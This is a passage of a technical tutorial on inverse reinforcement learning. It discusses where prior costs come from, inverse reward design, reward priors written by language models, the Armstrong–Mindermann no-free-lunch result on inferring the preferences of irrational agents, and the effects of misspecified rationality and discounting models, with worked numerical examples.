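Held-out demonstrations can reveal a weight so small that the apprentice copies accidents in the training sample, but they cannot reveal a mistake that the expert makes consistently. If the shop manager always keeps too little stock, the held-out records show the same small orders. Validation then favours imitating the manager, even if the prior is correct and a larger α would give a better policy.

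Held-out behaviour from the same environment also cannot separate costs that predict the same behaviour. In the corridor example, the cost that penalises waiting and the cost that penalises being in the corridor give every held-out step the same probability. Their validation scores are therefore equal, however many recordings are used, even though the two costs lead to different plans once someone swaps the controls.

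The learner needs validation data from an environment where the candidate costs predict different behaviour. For example, a single recording of an expert with swapped controls would be evidence about which of the two costs is right. Economists have used similar comparisons. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) studies agents that gather information at a cost until they decide to stop. The cost of stopping differs between environments, and the observer looks for costs under which the agent's strategy in each environment is at least as good there as the strategies it used in the others. Observing the agent in more environments adds more of these conditions, which shrinks the set of costs that fit.

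### Where a prior cost can come from

A prior cost is useful if it contains information that the demonstrations lack. Besides market prices, it can come from an engineer's knowledge of how much energy a movement uses, or from studies of a similar expert in another environment. Junca and Leiva rule out deriving ĉ from the same demonstrations, because projecting such a prior would leave it unchanged.

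In Bayesian terms, deriving ĉ this way counts the same evidence twice. In the earlier example with two possible costs, using the posterior probability of 0.59 as a new prior and applying the same five observations again would raise it to 0.95, as if there had been ten.

### A designer's stated cost as evidence

Sometimes the prior is a cost that a designer wrote for a robot. Projecting it treats every entry as a direct guess at the true cost. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that this takes the stated cost too literally, because designers usually have particular training environments in mind and check that the robot behaves well there. The stated cost is therefore evidence about good behaviour in those environments, but may be arbitrary elsewhere.

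Their model gives the probability that a designer with true cost c states the cost ĉ. This probability is proportional to

e^(−β · true cost of the behaviour that ĉ produces in training),

where β measures how reliable the designer is. Suppose a designer can state one of two costs, and these lead to behaviour with true costs of 0 and 1. With β = 1 the designer states the better one 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. Bayes' theorem then turns the stated cost into a posterior distribution over true costs. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true cost may come from a different set than the costs a designer can state.

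Suppose a designer writes the costs (0, 1, 1) for an environment where only actions 1 and 2 are available. The third entry has no effect on training behaviour, so inverse reward design leaves the learner as uncertain about the cost of action 3 as it was before. Projection would keep c₃ = 1 and give it the same weight as the entries the designer had tested.

Exact inference is hard because it requires comparing the stated cost with every cost the designer could have stated, and each comparison involves solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of the alternatives or replace the stated cost with the behaviour it produces in training. In the second approximation, the robot runs maximum-entropy IRL as if it had been given β demonstrations of that behaviour. The stated cost then leaves the same ambiguities as demonstrations from the training environment would.

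"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid called Lavaland. The designer expected grass, dirt and a target, but the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the stated cost literally often crossed the lava. The posterior included costs that penalised lava heavily, because they fitted the training behaviour as well as the stated cost did. A robot using the method planned for the worst cost in a sample from this posterior and entered the lava less often, even when it had no feature for lava, only 50 numerical measurements of each cell. The task was much harder when a classifier had first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, because it could label lava as a target.

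Planning for the worst cost requires a point of comparison, since adding a constant to a cost can change which option looks safest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each option with average behaviour in training, though they expect the right comparison to depend on the situation. Planning for the worst would also make a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a prior distribution that includes something close to the true cost, and its model of the designer does not cover systematic mistakes.

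### Priors from language models

Language models can now write prior costs from a description of a task. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a short description and the source code of a simulated environment, and asked it to write a reward. They took the best-performing of five candidates, held it fixed, and trained a neural network to add a correction, using choices between pairs of short recordings of the robot rather than expert demonstrations. They limited the correction to between −1 and 1 instead of using the squared penalty that a Gaussian prior implies.

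For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 identified the three relevant quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but added them, whereas the true reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term. A walker that stood still at the right height could therefore earn half the maximum reward. GPT-5's reward also penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, which the true reward does not.

Learned corrections made up for many errors in the prior. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the robot succeeded at most 60% of the time with prior rewards alone and 100% of the time after correction. It also reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of a hand-written prior. They explain that the network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn that lower values are better.

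Projection from demonstrations lacks this robustness. Suppose the true cost is (0, 1, 1), the prior is its negative, (0, −1, −1), and the expert always takes action 1. The projection is then (−⅔, −⅔, −⅔), which makes all actions equally good. The robot-arm tests normally supplied 50 new comparisons every 5,000 steps. Because these comparisons were drawn from the robot's own attempts, they could show whether one wrong action was better than another, which demonstrations from an expert that never makes mistakes cannot show.

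Good priors also protected against bad data. When 15% of the comparisons in a button-pressing task were wrong, the robot succeeded 48.7% of the time with GPT-5's prior and 2.3% of the time with a standard method without a prior.

A language model can also supply a belief about the form of the cost. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, asked GPT-4o which of 19 numbers describing a scene mattered for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". They then penalised the learned reward for changing when an irrelevant number changed:

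λ · Σ |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|, summed over the numbers j marked irrelevant.

With clear instructions, GPT-4o found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. On average, a method that used the instructions without these marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. The penalty also worked better than deleting the numbers marked irrelevant. Deletion did badly with GPT-4o's marks, especially as demonstrations accumulated, probably because no amount of data could restore a relevant number that had been deleted. With a finite penalty, the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark.

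When an instruction was ambiguous, such as "Stay away", Hwang and colleagues showed GPT-5 the demonstration and asked what the person meant. It interpreted the instruction correctly 76.4% of the time. This helped, but the prior was no longer independent of the demonstration. They also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of interpretations, and a user who did not know the right answers could not tell which round that was.

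In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes reward code directly from expert trajectories. The code is easier to inspect than a neural network, and the model's general knowledge may steer it towards plausible rewards. But using that code as ĉ alongside the same trajectories would again count the evidence twice.

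## When the expert's rationality is also unknown

Every feasible set so far has depended on an assumed link between costs and behaviour, whether that the expert was exactly optimal, sought entropy, or followed the softmax rule. People also procrastinate, misjudge probabilities and act out of habit. If the learner has to infer the link as well, the unknown is a pair made up of a cost and a planner, where a planner is a rule that turns any cost into a policy.

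### Every cost fits with some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that when the expert's rationality is also unknown, behaviour alone cannot rule out any cost. For any policy and any cost, some planner produces that policy from that cost. For example, a planner could ignore the cost and always return the policy. The result is a no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions.

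The table gives five explanations of an expert that always takes action 1. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate.

| Pair | Planner | Cost | What the expert wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes action 1 whatever the cost | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing |
| Greedy | Picks the lowest immediate cost | (−1, 0, 0) | To take action 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the highest immediate cost | (1, 0, 0) | To avoid action 1 |
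| Ordinary | Minimises total cost | (0, 0.3, 0.5) | Action 1, then 2, then 3 |
| Negated | Maximises total cost | (0, −0.3, −0.5) | Action 3, then 2, then 1 |

Watching the expert in other environments can narrow down the cost when the planner is known, but not when it is unknown, because an agent that minimises c and an agent that maximises −c behave identically in every environment. A recording of the robot with swapped controls could show whether it dislikes waiting or dislikes the corridor, but only if the learner already knows that the robot is trying to keep its costs low.

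Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the learner follows, there is a cost under which that policy's excess cost is at least half the largest possible. With three actions and costs between −1 and 1, the largest possible excess cost is 2. The safest policy takes each action a third of the time, but its excess cost can still reach 1.33.

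### Why a simplicity prior does not help

A natural response is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the cost gives the policy. This takes one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
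2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, it assigns −1 to the policy's action and 0 to all others, and adds a search for the smallest number.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. A short program can also negate any pair, by reversing the sign of the cost and having the planner reverse it back. The negation of the true pair is therefore about as simple as the true pair.

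The planner in an indifferent pair may even compute the true cost. The shortest program for someone's behaviour could work by computing what they want and then how they pursue it. The indifferent pair puts this computation inside the planner and gives zero as the cost. It predicts behaviour perfectly and causes problems only when someone extracts the zero cost and plans with it.

Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Adding running time to program length still leaves the indifferent pair about as simple as the policy. Penalising only the cost's complexity favours the indifferent pair, and penalising only the planner's favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the cost to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs but should still allow hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere.

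### What the argument assumes

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as negation take little code, but acknowledge that another language could encode the true pair as the single digit 0. They note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Two pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior gives a program of n bits a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. If the negated pair needs ten more bits than the true one, its prior probability is 1,024 times lower, which in practice would be enough to select the true pair. But those ten bits would come from how the programming language expresses minimising and maximising, not from anything about the expert.

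Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases would contain many details, such as how far an irrelevant number changes the price they will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The true pair therefore plausibly contains information that the policy does not. The result about negated costs does not depend on this conjecture.

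Nor does the theorem cover priors that say something specific about people. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy π given a cost c is

P(π | c) = Σ P(π | c, p) P(p), summed over planners p,

so it has no value until someone supplies P(p). A learner can reject the negated pair by assuming that people rarely seek out what they like least.

A prior cost can also help identify the planner. Suppose the prior cost is ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), and the learner compares two pairs of planner and cost, one that minimises (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) and one that maximises its negation. The squared distances of these costs from ĉ are 0.08 and 2.36. If both planners are equally probable, a Gaussian prior centred on ĉ with standard deviation 0.71 for each entry makes the first pair about ten times as probable as the second. Demonstrations cannot change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

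Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and cannot be derived from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and errors, so people must share some of these assumptions.

They also consider examining the expert's internal algorithm. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her algorithm could show which is true, but only to someone who knows what its variables stand for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

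### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. They assumed that an expert plans the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the learner is given the expert's rewards in some tasks. It trains a neural network to plan like the expert in those tasks, then searches for the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour in the others. The second is that the expert is close to optimal. In this case, the learner trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the expert's behaviour.

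They tested both versions on random 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrated policies from each of 12 simulated experts. Six experts had no random noise. Of these, one was optimal, two discounted the future inconsistently, one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. The other six used the same planning rules with softmax noise. The table shows the reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as an average percentage of the maximum.

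| Planner used for inference | Experts without noise | Experts with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal expert | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes a softmax expert | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network adjusted from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 |
| Network adjusted without that start | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal expert | 96 | 48 |

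When both used the same kind of network, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. That holds for the experts without noise, where the exact planner did better even though five of the six experts were biased. The grids may have made these biases matter less, since an expert that eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. With noisy experts, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones. The experiments didn't include an exact planner that allows for noise, which would be a fairer comparison.

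The network that did not start near optimality illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. When the expert was optimal, this network correctly predicted 72.4% of the expert's actions in grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near optimality. Yet planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 88.5% for the other network. Even accurate predictions in new environments are therefore not evidence that the learner has found the right cost.

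*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) omits the planner and learns a direct map from behaviour to rewards, using tasks with known rewards. This works only if someone supplies those rewards and the expert makes similar mistakes in the new tasks.

A more modest approach keeps the softmax rule and fits only its reliability β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that overestimating people's rationality can make the inferred reward much less accurate, and that fitting β to human data helps even when people have systematic biases. The earlier choice between (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1) shows why overestimating β causes errors. If β is 1, seeing the expert take action 2 once should divide the odds of (0, 1, 1) by 1.6. A learner that assumes β = 5 divides them by 58 after the same observation.

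Fitting the amount of noise is not always enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. They also found that an irrational person's behaviour can reveal more about the reward than a rational person's if the bias is modelled correctly. The entropy-seeking expert is a simple case, since its less frequent choices reveal gaps that an optimal expert's behaviour would not.

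### Which errors in the model are tolerable

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how wrong a model of the expert can be before inference fails, given unlimited data. An error is tolerable if every cost the learner might return has the same optimal policies as the true cost. A stricter test requires every such cost to rank all policies in the same order as the true cost does.

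| Learner's model | Error | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Wrong β | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Softmax | Expert uses every action, and the best ones most often, but not by the softmax rule | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Entropy-seeking | Wrong λ | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Exactly optimal | Any | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Any of the three | Wrong discount factor or transition law, by any amount | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

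Apart from shaping, a wrong β or λ only rescales the recovered cost, so it does not change how the cost ranks policies. With little data, a wrong value can still do harm, as the example with β = 5 shows. In the second row, a softmax learner finds the best action but can misjudge the others, as with the earlier expert that made its mistakes at random.

An error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can reverse the plan. Suppose the robot in the corridor dislikes waiting, seeks entropy with λ = 1 and walks to its dock with probability 0.9 at each step. Its discount factor is 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.9. Under the learner's assumption, one cost that fits the robot's behaviour exactly is 2.3 for waiting, −269.9 for walking and 30 for each step at the dock.

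| Discount factor used for planning | Total cost of walking at once | Total cost of waiting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 23.0 |
| 0.91 | 33.4 | 25.6 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, the one-off prize for walking almost exactly offsets the later cost of being at the dock. At 0.91, the prize is too small to offset that cost, so a planner with the correct discount factor waits forever.

A rule that prefers small costs would not choose this one, but the paper's appendix proves that no selection rule can restore the guarantee. A rule returns one cost for each policy, and the true cost may be any other that fits. The appendix measures the distance between costs on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite costs are 1 apart. If two costs that are 1 apart both fit, the cost the rule returns is at least 0.5 from one of them.

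Restricting the true cost as well as the learned one can help, but only if the expert's cost actually satisfies the restriction, and even then the problem can remain. All these results concern the worst case, so they do not show how often a small error causes a large one.

Small errors in the estimated policy could also reverse the recovered cost. At β = 1, a softmax expert takes action 1 with probability 0.336 under the cost (0, 0.01, 0.01) and 0.331 under the opposite cost, (0, −0.01, −0.01). Excluding small costs does not solve this, because adding 1 to every entry makes both costs larger without changing the behaviour.

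### Experts with inconsistent discounting

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, with the weights γᵗ used so far. Studies of human choice suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weights 1/(1 + kt), fits better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, the benefit afterwards has a cost of −30, and going home costs nothing.

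With k = 1, the whole plan costs 1 + 16/2 − 30/3 = −1 in advance, so it is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising costs 16 − 30/2 = 1, so going home is better. Three kinds of agent respond differently:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises.
- A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership.

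Suppose an observer sees the naive agent buy a membership and go home. If the observer assumes exponential discounting, optimal choices and no cost for going home, they must infer that buying a membership costs nothing or is pleasant in itself. This inferred cost fits the behaviour but doesn't capture why the agent bought the membership.

Skalse and Abate study softmax versions of all three agents in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In nearly all such environments, for every true cost there is another that predicts the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds unless γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step, which is 0.5 for k = 1. Even with a correct model of the person's discounting, a learner therefore needs further assumptions about the cost to plan consistently on the person's behalf.

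The expert's beliefs may be unknown too. Someone who avoids a motorway may dislike it or think it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how ambiguity about an agent's model of the world affects what can be predicted about its choices in new situations.

### What a penalty on the cost cannot correct

A cost regulariser only compares costs, so it cannot correct a wrong assumption about the expert's planner, and it can make the error harder to notice. Suppose the true cost is (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), an analyst correctly guesses it and uses it as the prior, and the expert takes action 1 out of habit. A learner that assumes an optimal expert projects this prior to (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). The new cost is close to the prior and fits the behaviour perfectly, so the analyst would see no sign in the result that the expert chose action 1 out of habit rather than because of its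 cost.

An entropy term does not expose the error either, because maximum-entropy IRL can explain any policy that uses every action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the expert does not follow the model, the recovered reward may not be the expert's own.

If the planner can vary and only the cost is penalised, the demonstrations have no effect on the result. Every cost fits the demonstrations when paired with some planner, so the learner returns the cost with the lowest penalty. This is ĉ if the penalty is for deviating from a prior cost ĉ, and the zero cost if it is a norm, sparsity or rank penalty.

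The learner therefore has to score planners as well. It could minimise

ψ(c) + φ(p), subject to the planner p producing the observed policy from c,

where ψ is the cost regulariser and φ measures how implausible a planner is. In the habit example, let ψ be the squared distance from ĉ and give an optimal planner a penalty of zero. Explaining the behaviour by a different cost then carries a total penalty of 0.08. If φ gives the habit a penalty of 0.05, the learner keeps ĉ and infers a habit, but if the penalty is 0.1, it changes the cost instead.

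An experiment that adds a fee of 0.3 to action 1 could settle this question, because an optimal expert with costs (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) would switch to action 2 and a habitual expert would not. But no experiment on behaviour can distinguish a pair from its negation, so that choice has to come from ψ or φ.
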